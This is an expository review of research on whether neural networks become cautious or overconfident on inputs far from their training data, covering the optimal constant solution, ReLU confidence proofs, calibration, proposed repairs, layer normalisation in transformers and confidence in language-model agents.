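# Whether neural networks fall back on cautious defaults or grow overconfident far from their training data

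## The two claims and the terms needed to compare them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, an algorithm runs the network on examples, scores its errors with a loss function, and adjusts the weights to lower the score. The trained network is often very accurate on inputs that resemble its examples. Training does much less to determine its output on inputs unlike any of those examples, and two bodies of research have reached seemingly opposite conclusions about that output.

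A running example comes from *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023), which trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten equally common classes such as airplane, automobile and frog. The network outputs a probability for each class, and for a clean photograph of an automobile, most of the probability should fall on "automobile". As random noise in the automobile photographs increased, the average output moved toward 10% for every class, which is each class's share of the training data. The paper hypothesises that when inputs are high-dimensional, a network's output tends to drift toward one fixed output as the inputs become less like the training data, and it supports this with results on eight datasets.

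The rival claim is that the probability of a single class should rise to nearly 100%. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that this happens in a very common family of networks as inputs move far enough from the data. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, still count it among the established limits of deep networks. The proof requires inputs that can grow without bound, and pixel brightness is bounded, so the theorem does not strictly apply to the noisy cars. Even so, the high confidence it would lead one to expect conflicts with the flattening that Kang and colleagues observed.

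### Strange inputs, probabilities and calibration

The training distribution is the population of inputs from which a network's training examples came. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is one that this population would rarely or never produce. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021) note in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* that machine learning models are commonly built on the assumption that test data come from the same distribution as the training data, although in practice they may receive any kind of input.

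The OOD label covers two different situations. A noisy photograph of a car is unusual, but "automobile" is still the right answer, so high confidence is a fault only when the predicted label is wrong. A photograph of a cathedral belongs to none of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, so high confidence in any of them is an error. Kang and colleagues study unusual inputs that still have a correct label, while much of the research on detecting OOD inputs, as Salehi and colleagues describe it, concerns inputs whose content lies outside the known classes.

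The last layer of a classifier produces one raw score per class, a logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1,\dots,z_K$ into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k=\frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}e^{z_j}}$$

If three classes have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. Multiplying every logit by five raises the leading class to 99.3%, while dividing the original logits by ten gives 37%, 33% and 30%. Scaling the logits this way changes the spread of the probabilities but not the ranking of the classes. Much of the dispute is therefore about whether logits grow or shrink as inputs get further from the training data.

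A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives its preferred answer, the largest of the $p_k$. Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions made with confidence 0.8, 80 should be correct. Formally, for a predicted class $\hat Y$, true class $Y$ and confidence $\hat P$, perfect calibration requires

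$$\Pr(\hat Y=Y\mid \hat P=p)=p\quad\text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1.}$$

The usual summary measure, expected calibration error, sorts predictions into bins by confidence and averages the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network from 1998 with a 110-layer network from 2016. The older network's average confidence closely matched its accuracy, while the newer network's average confidence was substantially higher than its accuracy. Their paper did a lot to establish the view that modern networks are overconfident even on familiar inputs.

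That view is partly outdated, because *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that several more recent image models are underconfident on familiar inputs. One of them, ConvNeXt, classified 86.2% of images correctly on the ImageNet benchmark, but its confidence was too low, giving it a calibration error of 0.094. An older, less accurate model had an error of 0.038. On corrupted images, confidence generally rose relative to accuracy in both old and new models, which brought the two closer together in the underconfident models.

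A network can become less confident and more overconfident at the same time, because overconfidence is measured relative to accuracy. For example, a classifier's confidence might fall from 95% to 60% on corrupted images while its accuracy falls from 95% to 30%. One paper could therefore report growing overconfidence under shift and another falling confidence, and both may be right about the same network. Hein and colleagues prove the stronger claim that confidence itself rises toward 100%.

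### The optimal constant solution

Kang and colleagues have a name for the fixed output toward which their networks drifted. The optimal constant solution (OCS) is the one output that would minimise average training loss if the network could not see its input. For $N$ training examples with labels $y_1,\dots,y_N$ and a loss function $\mathcal{L}$, it is

$$f^{*}_{\text{constant}}=\arg\min_{f}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathcal{L}(f,y_i).$$

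The inputs $x_i$ do not appear in the formula. The same $f$ is used for every example, so the best $f$ depends only on the labels and the loss function.

Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, penalizes each example by $-\log p_y$, where $p_y$ is the probability the network gave to the correct class. If a share $\pi_k$ of the training labels belongs to class $k$, a constant output has average loss $-\sum_k \pi_k\log p_k$. This loss is lowest when $p_k=\pi_k$ for every class, so the optimal constant solution (OCS) is the list of class frequencies.

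Under squared error the penalty is $(y-f)^2$. Setting the derivative of the average to zero gives the mean label.

The third case is a network that outputs a whole bell curve, with a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and whose training loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood, $\log\sigma^2+(y-\mu)^2/\sigma^2$ up to constants. Here the best constant has $\mu$ equal to the mean label $\bar y$ and a variance equal to the average squared distance of the labels from that mean:

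$$\sigma^2=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(y_i-\bar y)^2.$$

This curve is usually wide because it has to cover all the variation among the labels. A network that can use its input needs to cover only the variation that the input doesn't explain.

Suppose a training set has ten pictures: seven cats, two dogs and a fox. The OCS under cross-entropy is 70% cat, 20% dog and 10% fox, which gives the lowest average loss of any constant prediction, about 0.80 (using natural logarithms). Assigning a third to each class gives an average loss of 1.10. Assigning 98% to cat and 1% to each of the others gives 1.40, because the three pictures that are not cats incur large losses. For a network that estimates age from photographs, with four training faces aged 20, 30, 40 and 70, the OCS under squared error is 40. Under the Gaussian loss it is a bell curve with mean 40 and variance $(400+100+0+900)/4=350$, a standard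 deviation of nearly 19 years.

Reversion is the movement of a network's outputs toward the OCS as inputs become more out-of-distribution. It is more specific than a loss of confidence. If the logits of the cat classifier all shrank to zero, it would give each class a probability of a third, which is less confident than the OCS. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally common classes, the OCS also gives every class the same probability, so the flattening of the noisy-car outputs does not by itself show whether the network is reverting to the OCS or its logits are just shrinking to zero.

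### Three questions that need separate answers

Whether the output approaches a constant depends on the network and its inputs, and researchers can measure this without judging whether the constant is desirable.

The OCS is not cautious for every training set. Kang and colleagues describe it as the maximally cautious prediction, which is right for ten equal classes, since 10% each is as uncertain as a classifier can be. But if 98 of every 100 scans in a medical dataset come from healthy patients, the OCS is 98% "healthy". A network that reverted completely to the OCS on a scan from an unfamiliar machine would be 98% confident that the patient was well. If the patient were ill, reversion would have caused the kind of error that people hope it prevents. Under squared error, the network outputs only a number, with no measure of uncertainty, so whether that number is cautious depends on how someone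 uses it.

Whether caution is safe depends on what the cautious action leads to, so no property of the network's output can settle it. Guo and colleagues give two cases in which low confidence should change what happens next: a self-driving car should rely more on its other sensors, and an automated diagnosis system should hand over to a doctor. Both assume that a better source of judgment is available. A car that brakes whenever its camera image is unclear is probably safe on an empty street but in serious danger on a level crossing.

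Answering yes to one of these questions does not settle the other two. Even very good evidence of reversion in image classifiers is not enough to conclude that a system will behave safely on unfamiliar inputs.

### What "confident" means for an agent

The last of the three questions is about actions. An agent chooses actions based on what it observes, and the rule it uses, whether learned or written, is called its policy. "Answer if confidence is above 90%, otherwise ask a person" is a written policy. A language model agent is a language model that acts over many steps through tools such as a browser or a command line, and its policy is mostly learned.

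*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent with a goal $g$. At step $t$, the agent has a history $H_t$ of earlier steps, receives an observation $o_t$, and produces written reasoning $r_t$, an action $a_t$ and a set of uncertainty signals $s_t$. It samples all three together from its policy $\pi$, which is a probability distribution. This notation distinguishes the probabilities in $\pi$, the uncertainty the agent reports in $s_t$ and the action $a_t$, which ordinary speech conflates even though they can all disagree.

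Token probability is the closest equivalent to a classifier's confidence. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a softmax over its vocabulary gives the probability of each next token. Even this measure can vary widely for the same answer, depending on the text before it. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) took fixed answers from five open models and changed only the preceding text. The answers had an average token score of 0.15 after a bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had produced them.

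Stated confidence is the figure or phrase a model gives when someone asks how sure it is. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and rate their confidence, then let them either commit to the answer or replace it with "I don't know". In the four models that answered without extended reasoning, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones moderately well. A randomly chosen right answer outscored a randomly chosen wrong one 62% to 80% of the time, where chance is 50%. For confidence stated on a ten-step verbal scale, the range was only 53% to 65%. Stated confidence was noticeably better at predicting whether the model would later commit.

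Conduct is what the agent does, whether it answers, acts, stops, or asks. It is connected to the internal signals. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) altered the internal activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction associated with confidence. The model abstained less when they pushed the activations toward high confidence and more when they pushed them toward low confidence.

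Models can still fail to act on the confidence they state. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, gave models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining, and a loss of $\lambda$ points for a wrong answer. With confidence $c$, answering has an expected value of $c-\lambda(1-c)$, so a model should answer only when $c$ is at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$. That threshold is 91% at a penalty of 10 and 99% at a penalty of 100. The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty. On a set of very hard expert questions, with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its choices to answer or abstain were consistent with its stated confidence only 26% of the time.

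This is compatible with Kumaran's result that stated confidence goes with later commitment, because the two experiments measure different things. Kumaran asked whether, with the rules held fixed, a model abandons the answers it rated lower. Wang and colleagues asked whether the cut-off moves when the stakes change. An agent can rank its own answers sensibly and still apply a cut-off that is far too low for the situation. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in tasks with several steps. They placed agents in simple grid worlds described in text, and found that information about the state of the world was often more reliably present inside the model than reflected in its behaviour.

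In long tasks, calibration at each step does not guarantee calibration over the whole task, as Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) show in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*. A classifier that gives a single answer does not have this problem. Suppose an agent is right 95% of the time at each of 20 steps, and its confidence at each step is 95%. If the errors are independent, the agent finishes without a mistake about 36% of the time. If they all stem from one early misunderstanding, so that the steps succeed or fail together, it does so 95% of the time, even though its confidence at each step is the same.

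### Two early observations

Both claims about strange inputs grew out of work on much simpler systems. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) used evolutionary algorithms that started with random images, kept the ones a trained network scored most highly for some class, mutated those, and repeated. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 generations produced images that no person would recognise as digits but that the network classified with at least 99.99% confidence. They then retrained the network with the fooling images in a class of their own, but repeating the process produced new ones.

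A network trained on ImageNet's thousand classes of photographs was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated pixels independently, median confidence reached only about 22% after 20,000 generations, although 45 classes yielded images above 99%. A method that favoured regular patterns raised the median to 88%. These experiments show that a search can find meaningless images that a network classifies with high confidence. They are weak evidence of how confident a network would be on strange inputs that arise by chance, because the search discarded every image that failed to raise confidence.

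Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave trained classifiers noise and ordinary images from other datasets, without searching for particular inputs, and recorded the softmax confidence. It tended to be lower than on familiar inputs. When a CIFAR-10 classifier was shown photographs of scenes such as rooms and landscapes, its confidence was higher on the familiar image in about 95% of random pairings, so low confidence is a useful sign that an input is unfamiliar. But its confidence on the scenes still averaged 72%. A digit classifier's confidence on random noise averaged 91%, even though it was more confident on the real digit in about 90% of pairings. Kang and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that confidence falls on unfamiliar inputs, while Hein and colleagues cite it as a case of high confidence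 far from the training data.

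## Proofs that confidence grows without limit

The theorem by Hein and colleagues relies on the fact that a ReLU network, however complex near its training data, becomes a single linear function far enough from the origin along any straight line. The logits then grow in proportion to distance, usually at different rates, and the softmax converts the widening gap between them into near-certain predictions.

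### Why one linear formula takes over

A unit in a ReLU network adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs. If the total is positive, the unit is on and outputs that total. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero. Take a network with one input $x$ and two hidden units, $\text{ReLU}(x-1)$ and $\text{ReLU}(x-3)$, whose output is twice the first minus the second. Below 1 both units are off and the output is 0. Between 1 and 3 only the first is on, and the output is $2x-2$. Above 3 both are on and the output is $x+1$. Both units stay on as $x$ increases further, so this last formula holds however large $x$ becomes.

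Larger networks work the same way. Once it is settled which units are on, each layer is just a multiplication by a matrix and an addition of constants, and a chain of such steps collapses into one. For a network with two hidden layers,

$$f(x)=W_3\Sigma_2\big(W_2\Sigma_1(W_1x+b_1)+b_2\big)+b_3=Vx+a.$$

Here the $W$s and $b$s are the weights and constants of the layers, and each $\Sigma$ is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit that is on and a 0 for every unit that is off. Inputs that produce the same on-off pattern share the same $V$ and $a$, and they form a region. A network with $N$ hidden units has at most $2^N$ patterns, so the number of regions is finite. Each region is also convex, meaning that the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. This holds because each unit's on-off state confines the region to one side of a flat boundary, and the overlap of half-spaces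 is always convex.

Multiplying an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$ moves it along a ray from the origin. For an image in which black is zero, this makes the picture brighter. A ray that leaves a convex region cannot return to it, because a convex region contains the whole segment between any two of its points. There are only finitely many regions, so beyond some value of $\alpha$ the ray stays in one of them.

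### From a linear formula to near-certainty

In that last region, the logit of class $k$ is $\alpha s_k+a_k$, where $s_k$ is the product of the $k$-th row of $V$ with $x$. The number $s_k$ is the rate at which the logit grows along the ray. Let $m$ be the class with the highest rate. Its softmax probability is

$$p_m=\frac{1}{1+\sum_{k\neq m}\exp\big(-\alpha(s_m-s_k)+a_k-a_m\big)}.$$

If class $m$ alone has the highest rate, every difference $s_m-s_k$ is positive, so each exponential shrinks to zero as $\alpha$ grows and $p_m$ approaches 1, which completes the proof.

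The argument fails if two classes tie for the fastest-growing logit, because they then share the probability however far the input moves along the ray. Two classes with identical rows in $V$ would tie along every ray where their logits grow fastest, so Hein and colleagues assume that no region has a $V$ with two identical rows. Ties can then occur only along a set of directions with zero volume, so the theorem holds for almost any input.

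The assumption fails if, for example, every unit in the last hidden layer outputs zero throughout an outer region. All the rows of $V$ are then zero, and the network's output is constant there. Hein and colleagues find it hard to imagine that a normally trained network would have identical rows in all its outer regions, and they leave open how training could produce such a network.

Suppose two logits grow as $0.5\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$. The gap between them is $0.3\alpha$, so the confidence is $1/(1+e^{-0.3\alpha})$, which is about 57% at $\alpha=1$, 95% at $\alpha=10$ and 99.99% at $\alpha=30$. Temperature scaling, a standard recalibration method that divides all logits by a constant, only delays the rise. With a divisor of 10, the network reaches 99.99% at $\alpha=300$.

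The constants $a_k$ can also delay the rise in confidence. If the second logit is $0.2\alpha+6$, the second class has 99.7% of the probability at $\alpha=1$. Confidence then falls to 50% at $\alpha=20$, where the first class overtakes, and climbs back to 95% by $\alpha=30$. A network's confidence can therefore decline over a long stretch and still approach 100%, because the theorem describes only the limit as $\alpha$ grows.

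### How far out the effect begins

To measure how large $\alpha$ must be in practice, Hein and colleagues generated images of uniform random noise, multiplied each by a growing factor, and recorded the smallest factor at which confidence reached 99.9%. Over 10,000 trials, the median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. It was 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for the related 100-class set CIFAR-100, and 28.1 for SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. Training against noise raised the CIFAR-10 factor to 45.3 but did not remove the effect.

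Most of these scaled inputs are not valid images, because pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the multiplication pushes many of them above 1. The researchers therefore also clipped the values to the valid range. The ordinary networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the clipped images. At a factor of 8.1, clipping leaves about 88% of the values at their maximum, so these images are nearly white with coloured specks. They show that a network can be extremely overconfident on inputs with valid pixel values, but they are poor evidence of how often this happens by chance, because the researchers raised the brightness of each image until confidence was high.

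Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, showed how soon networks that output a number settle into linear growth, which the existence of a last region does not establish. They analysed two-layer ReLU networks in the neural tangent kernel regime, an idealisation with infinitely many hidden units and infinitely small training steps, in which the result of training has an explicit formula. Along any direction, the gap between the network's slope and its final value shrinks in proportion to $1/t$, where $t$ is the distance travelled. In experiments, ordinary finite networks also settled into linear growth, almost immediately. Straight lines fitted to their predictions just outside the training range had an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit.

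Linear growth is sometimes correct. If the true relationship is linear and the training data cover every direction from the origin, Xu and colleagues prove that their idealised network will learn it and continue it correctly, given enough data. In their experiments, errors were much larger when the data left some directions out, or when the target was a quadratic or a cosine. Rising confidence can also be correct. A classifier that predicts from temperature whether water will freeze should be more certain at −200 °C than at −2 °C. The growth described by the theorem becomes a problem when the pattern in the training data stops holding further out.

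In practice, often only one measurement is extreme, as when a hospital record contains one laboratory value in the wrong unit. Ulmer and Cinà (2021) extended the ray argument to this case in *Know Your Limits*. When a single feature grows and the rest stay fixed, the input again ends up in one region. Under somewhat stricter conditions on $V$, the confidence in one class approaches 100%.

They also proved that the output becomes less and less sensitive to further changes in the input, so the classifier's uncertainty levels off instead of growing as the patient becomes more unusual. Averaging several networks does not solve this. Each network's output approaches its own fixed value, so their average and the amount by which they disagree also level off.

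### Networks that level off

The theorem depends on the type of network. Hein and colleagues compared ReLU networks with radial basis function (RBF) networks, an older design that scores an input by its closeness to stored training examples. The logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(x)=\sum_l c_{kl}\,e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_l\rVert^2},$$

where $x_l$ is a training example, $c_{kl}$ is a learned coefficient and $\gamma$ sets how quickly closeness fades. Far from all the examples every term is nearly zero, so every logit is too, and the softmax gives each of the $K$ classes a probability close to $1/K$. The paper also works out how far is enough. Every probability is within $\epsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $r$ to the nearest training example satisfies

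$$r^2\ge\frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\!\left(\frac{C}{\ln(1+K\epsilon)}\right),$$

where $C$ measures the largest difference between the coefficients of two classes. With ten classes, $\gamma=1$ and $C=10$, a distance of about 2.2 brings every class within one percentage point of 10%. The RBF network falls back to equal shares whatever the class frequencies were, so its distant output matches the optimal constant solution only when the classes are equally common.

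How an ordinary network behaves far from its training data depends heavily on its activation function, the rule that turns a unit's total input into its output. Rocha and colleagues trained small networks to reproduce $y=x^2$ for $x$ between −3 and 3, then tested them outside that range. The output of a sigmoid unit flattens at both ends, and a network made of these units levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other.

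The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU that is common in language models, is flat on one side and rises on the other. Units with negative input weights rise in the opposite direction from units with positive ones, and trained networks usually contain both, so a GELU network can grow in both directions. Of 15 such networks, 14 did so without limit. One with 64 hidden units gave about 1,100 at $x=200$ and 1,180 at $x=-200$, while the correct value at both points is 40,000. In the other network, all the input weights had ended up positive, so every unit switched off on the left and the output returned to a constant there.

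These networks output a number, so the results apply directly to logits and only indirectly to confidence. In a classifier with sigmoid hidden units, the logits would level off, and confidence would level off below 100%. Confidence could still be very high, since a gap of 10 between two logits gives 99.995%.

### Proposed repairs

Hein and colleagues concluded that only a change of architecture could remove the problem. One proposal is to add an extra class for "none of the above". An ordinary extra class is not a reliable fix, because its logit also grows linearly and another class's logit may grow faster. In *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks*, Rashid, Hacker and colleagues (2024) computed the extra class's logit from the squares of the last hidden activations, with positive weights. This logit grows as $\alpha^2$,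 and they proved that for ReLU networks it eventually exceeds all the others in almost every direction.

Suppose the extra logit is $0.01\alpha^2$ and the other two are again $0.5\alpha$ and $0.2\alpha$. The extra class overtakes at $\alpha=50$, and by $\alpha=60$ it has 99.75% of the probability. The softmax is still highly confident, but now in the class that marks the input as unfamiliar. At $\alpha=30$, however, the first ordinary class would still have 99.7%. At such moderate distances the method relies on training, where the researchers use a separate collection of unfamiliar images to teach the network when to choose the extra class.

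The other main repair is approximate Bayesian treatment. Ordinary training produces a single value for each weight, as if the data had determined it exactly. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, put a bell curve around each trained value and averaged the network's predictions over the curves. Far from the data, a little uncertainty about the weights becomes a lot of uncertainty about the logits. For two classes, the confidence is approximately $1/(1+e^{-|z|})$, with

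$$z=\frac{\mu^{\top}\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^{\top}\Sigma\phi}}.$$

In this formula, $\phi$ is the vector of activations entering the last layer, $\mu$ contains that layer's trained weights, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix describing how uncertain those weights are. As the activations grow with $\alpha$, the numerator grows in proportion, and eventually the denominator does too, so $z$ levels off. If the gap between the logits is $0.3\alpha$ and its standard deviation is $0.2\alpha$, confidence at $\alpha=30$ is 91%, compared with 99.99% if weight uncertainty is ignored, and it never reaches 92%. The proof guarantees only that the ceiling is below 100%, and with a standard deviation of $0.05\alpha$ the ceiling is 99.99%.

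In experiments the treatment mostly worked well, even when Kristiadi and colleagues applied it only to the last layer of an already trained network. They trained a network on two CIFAR-10 classes that are hard to tell apart, then tested it on noise multiplied by 100. Its average confidence was 98.9% without the treatment and 50.6% with it, where 50% is the minimum possible. The proof covers only two classes, but the researchers also tested networks trained on all ten, using noise multiplied by 2,000. Confidence fell from 98.7% to 17.4% for CIFAR-10. For the handwritten digits it stayed at 99.9%, although treating every layer lowered it to 55.6%. The test favoured the treatment, because the researchers had set the width of the bell curves partly by looking for low confidence on noise. On real CIFAR-10 test images, last-layer treatment lowered average confidence from 97.1% to 92.8%.

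A third approach adds an estimate of how densely the training data cover each part of the network's internal feature space. *PRESCRIBE* (2025), a study of how single cells respond to interventions, reproduces the proof, which uses the same fact about rays. In the ray's last region, the features go to infinity and the estimated density falls to zero. The model uses that density as its measure of evidence, so it ends up with almost no evidence.

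### Bounded images, normalised layers and language models

Because pixel values are bounded, the theorem is most directly relevant to unnormalised networks whose inputs can grow very large, such as laboratory values, sensor readings and sums of money. A language model's input is even more restricted than an image. A prompt is a string of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and the model looks up a stored vector for each token, so a prompt cannot be scaled up along a ray as the theorem requires.

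The internal structure of language models is a second obstacle. Nearly all of them are transformers, which usually contain layer normalisation or a close variant. Layer normalisation takes a vector of activations, subtracts the mean of its entries and divides by their standard deviation. The vector (1, 2, 6) becomes roughly (−0.93, −0.46, 1.39), and so does (10, 20, 60), so multiplying the activations by a constant does not change the output. A learned rescaling usually follows, and *Stability of Transformers under Layer Normalization* (2025) proves that the result always lies on a fixed ellipsoid, which limits its length.

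Rashid and colleagues note that layer normalisation rules out arbitrarily high confidence, because the logits computed after it remain bounded. Batch normalisation, which is common in image classifiers, does not bound the logits, because at test time it uses means and standard deviations stored from training and is therefore a linear step.

*Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proved a more general result for infinitely wide, fully connected networks trained to convergence by gradient descent on squared error. Without layer normalisation, the expected output grows without limit for at least one training set. Including one such layer anywhere in the network keeps the expected output bounded for every training set, however distant the input. An extended version covers GELU networks.

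The guarantee depends on how training proceeds. The paper also shows that, even with layer normalisation, no single bound holds for all weight settings that fit the training data equally well.

In one experiment, Ziomek and colleagues trained small networks to predict a measure of structural deviation in proteins with a surface area below 20,000 square ångströms, then tested them on larger proteins. Networks with and without layer normalisation were similarly accurate on proteins of familiar size, but on the larger ones $R^2$ was 0.50 with it and 0.31 without. The researchers caution that a stable prediction may be wrong, for instance when the true trend continues upward.

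In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) derive a bound on a transformer's logits that holds for prompts of any length. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer have a maximum size. Each layer normalises its input before computing what to add to the running total, so each addition has a maximum size too. Because the number of layers is fixed, the final total is bounded, and so are the logits. Their measurements of the internal vectors' size at a range of prompt lengths supported the bound.

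The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that a language model's token probabilities approach 100% as its prompts become stranger. The model's logits are bounded, but the bound is loose enough to permit practically any level of confidence, so it does not make the model cautious. For example, suppose that the final normalised vector has 4,096 entries whose squares average 1, so its length is 64, and that the output weights of two tokens differ by a vector of length 1. The two tokens' logits could then differ by 64, which would make one token about $6\times10^{27}$ times as probable as the other.

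Rocha and colleagues argue that transformers still inherit the weaknesses of simpler networks, since every block contains a small feed-forward network of the kind they studied. But they claim unbounded growth only for regression networks without normalisation. A transformer may well extend a pattern to inputs where it no longer holds and give a confident wrong answer. That would be an ordinary failure to generalise, which does not follow from the ray argument.

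Making a prompt longer is the closest thing to moving outward along a ray. A lemma in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (2026) shows that replacing a passage in the middle of a prompt with another of the same length changes the output less and less as the text before and after it grows without limit. Roughly, this is because a transformer's attention weights sum to one, so a fixed passage gets a shrinking share of them. The output need not approach a constant, since it still depends on the surrounding text.

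*Asymptotic Behavior of Transformers* (2026) studies what happens when a fixed model generates text forever. Even the output of a three-token, single-layer, attention-only transformer can fail to converge, so the ReLU network's limit of 100% confidence has no general counterpart for endlessly growing text.

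## Measured outputs as inputs become stranger

The theorem about ReLU networks describes inputs far beyond any that most systems will receive. Kang and colleagues measured outputs on more plausible inputs by training networks on eight datasets and testing each network on altered or unfamiliar data of the same kind. Classifiers trained on photographs received sketches, clip art and artistic renderings of familiar classes, or new subtypes of those classes. Other networks received skin images from another country, blurred faces, or product reviews by new customers. The image networks were convolutional, and the text network was DistilBERT, a small transformer.

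The study covered the three losses discussed earlier. Some classifiers used cross-entropy, and others used squared error to predict the reward for each possible answer. The networks that estimated a continuous quantity, such as a person's age, used the Gaussian loss.

### How the study scored strangeness and reversion

To score how strange a test set was, the researchers trained a second, simpler model to distinguish test examples from training examples. For images, this was a linear classifier on features from a network pretrained on ImageNet, with half of its examples drawn from each set. The out-of-distribution (OOD) score was the average probability the classifier gave to test examples being from the test set. A score of 0.5 means the second model cannot distinguish the two sets, and 1 means it separates them perfectly.

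The other measure was the distance between the network's output and the OCS. For a classifier with output probabilities $p_k$ and training class shares $\pi_k$, Kang and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_k p_k\log\frac{p_k}{\pi_k},$$

which is zero when the two distributions are identical. They averaged it over all the inputs in a test set. The Gaussian networks used the equivalent formula for bell curves, and the squared-error networks used the average squared difference.

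Each test set is one point on a plot of distance against OOD score. The points slope downward for all three losses, so the easier a test set was to tell from the training data, the closer the outputs were to the OCS on average. Exceptions included adversarially altered digits and faces speckled with noise.

The Gaussian networks help distinguish reversion to the OCS from a general shrinking of the outputs, which the noisy cars could not do. If all of a Gaussian network's outputs shrank toward zero, its standard deviation would shrink too, and the network would look more certain. In tests with rotated digits and noisy photographs, the predicted variance instead rose toward the high variance of the OCS. The squared-error classifiers tested on CIFAR-10 offer similar evidence. The average reward for naming any given class was −3.5 points, and the predicted rewards moved toward that figure as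 noise increased, whereas shrinking outputs would have moved toward zero.

### Where the measures can mislead

The OOD score measures how easily two datasets can be told apart, which doesn't always match how hard the new one is for the network. Suppose the training set contains dogs of every colour and the test set contains only black ones. The second model can learn that a black coat makes an image more likely to come from the test set, so the score will be high. But the network has trained on many black dogs and should classify them well. Kang and colleagues acknowledge this problem, though they think the score was a reasonable guide for the datasets they used.

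The distance measure is informative only if the test sets have similar mixes of labels. If a network trained on the earlier set of 70% cats, 20% dogs and 10% foxes always gives 98% to the correct animal and 1% to each of the others, its average distance from the OCS is 2.16 on a test set of foxes and 0.28 on a test set of cats. Moving from the foxes to the cats would look like strong reversion, even though the network was equally confident on both.

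The Amazon review test has a further weakness. To enlarge the shift, the researchers kept only the new customers' reviews that the network had misclassified. Classifiers tend to be less confident when they are wrong, even on familiar inputs, so this filter alone would probably bring the outputs closer to the OCS. The study tested no other text, so its evidence of reversion is much weaker for language than for images.

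Each point on the plots is also an average over a whole test set, so the network can be confident and wrong on many individual inputs even when the trend is downward.

### Confidence on noise and unrelated images

Hein and colleagues measured confidence on images with ordinary pixel values as well as on the scaled-up noise discussed earlier. They trained four networks and showed each one its own test images, several unrelated image collections, and noise. They made this noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random, then blurring the result and stretching its contrast. The table gives average confidence after ordinary training, with a range where there were several unrelated collections.

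| Training data | Own test images | Unrelated images | Noise | Adversarial noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 99.1% | 49.2–82.1% | 46.3% | 100.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 98.0% | 72.2–73.2% | 72.0% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.9% | 73.8–80.0% | 82.5% | 100.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.1% | 53.1–59.2% | 61.4% | 100.0% |

Except in the last column, every network was less confident on strange images than on its own test images. Kang and colleagues report the same trend, although these measurements come from the paper that proved the opposite limit. But confidence was still far too high. None of the unrelated images belonged to a CIFAR-10 class, yet the CIFAR-10 network's average confidence on house numbers was 80.0%, where the OCS would give 10%.

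The two papers' measures can be put on one scale. For a ten-class network with equally common classes, an output that gives 95% to one class and splits the rest evenly has a KL distance of 1.99 from the OCS. At 80% confidence, the distance is 1.36. On one of Kang and colleagues' plots, this drop of about a third would show clear movement toward the OCS, but someone relying on the answer would still see 80% confidence in a meaningless label.

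How far confidence falls matters if a system uses low confidence to reject strange inputs. With the cut-off set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 test images, the CIFAR-10 network would also accept 78% of the house numbers and 82% of the noise. The digit network would accept almost none of the noise. Its average confidence on noise, 46.3%, is well below the 91% that Hendrycks and Gimpel recorded for a digit classifier on random noise. The two experiments used different noise and different training, so neither figure applies to digit classifiers in general.

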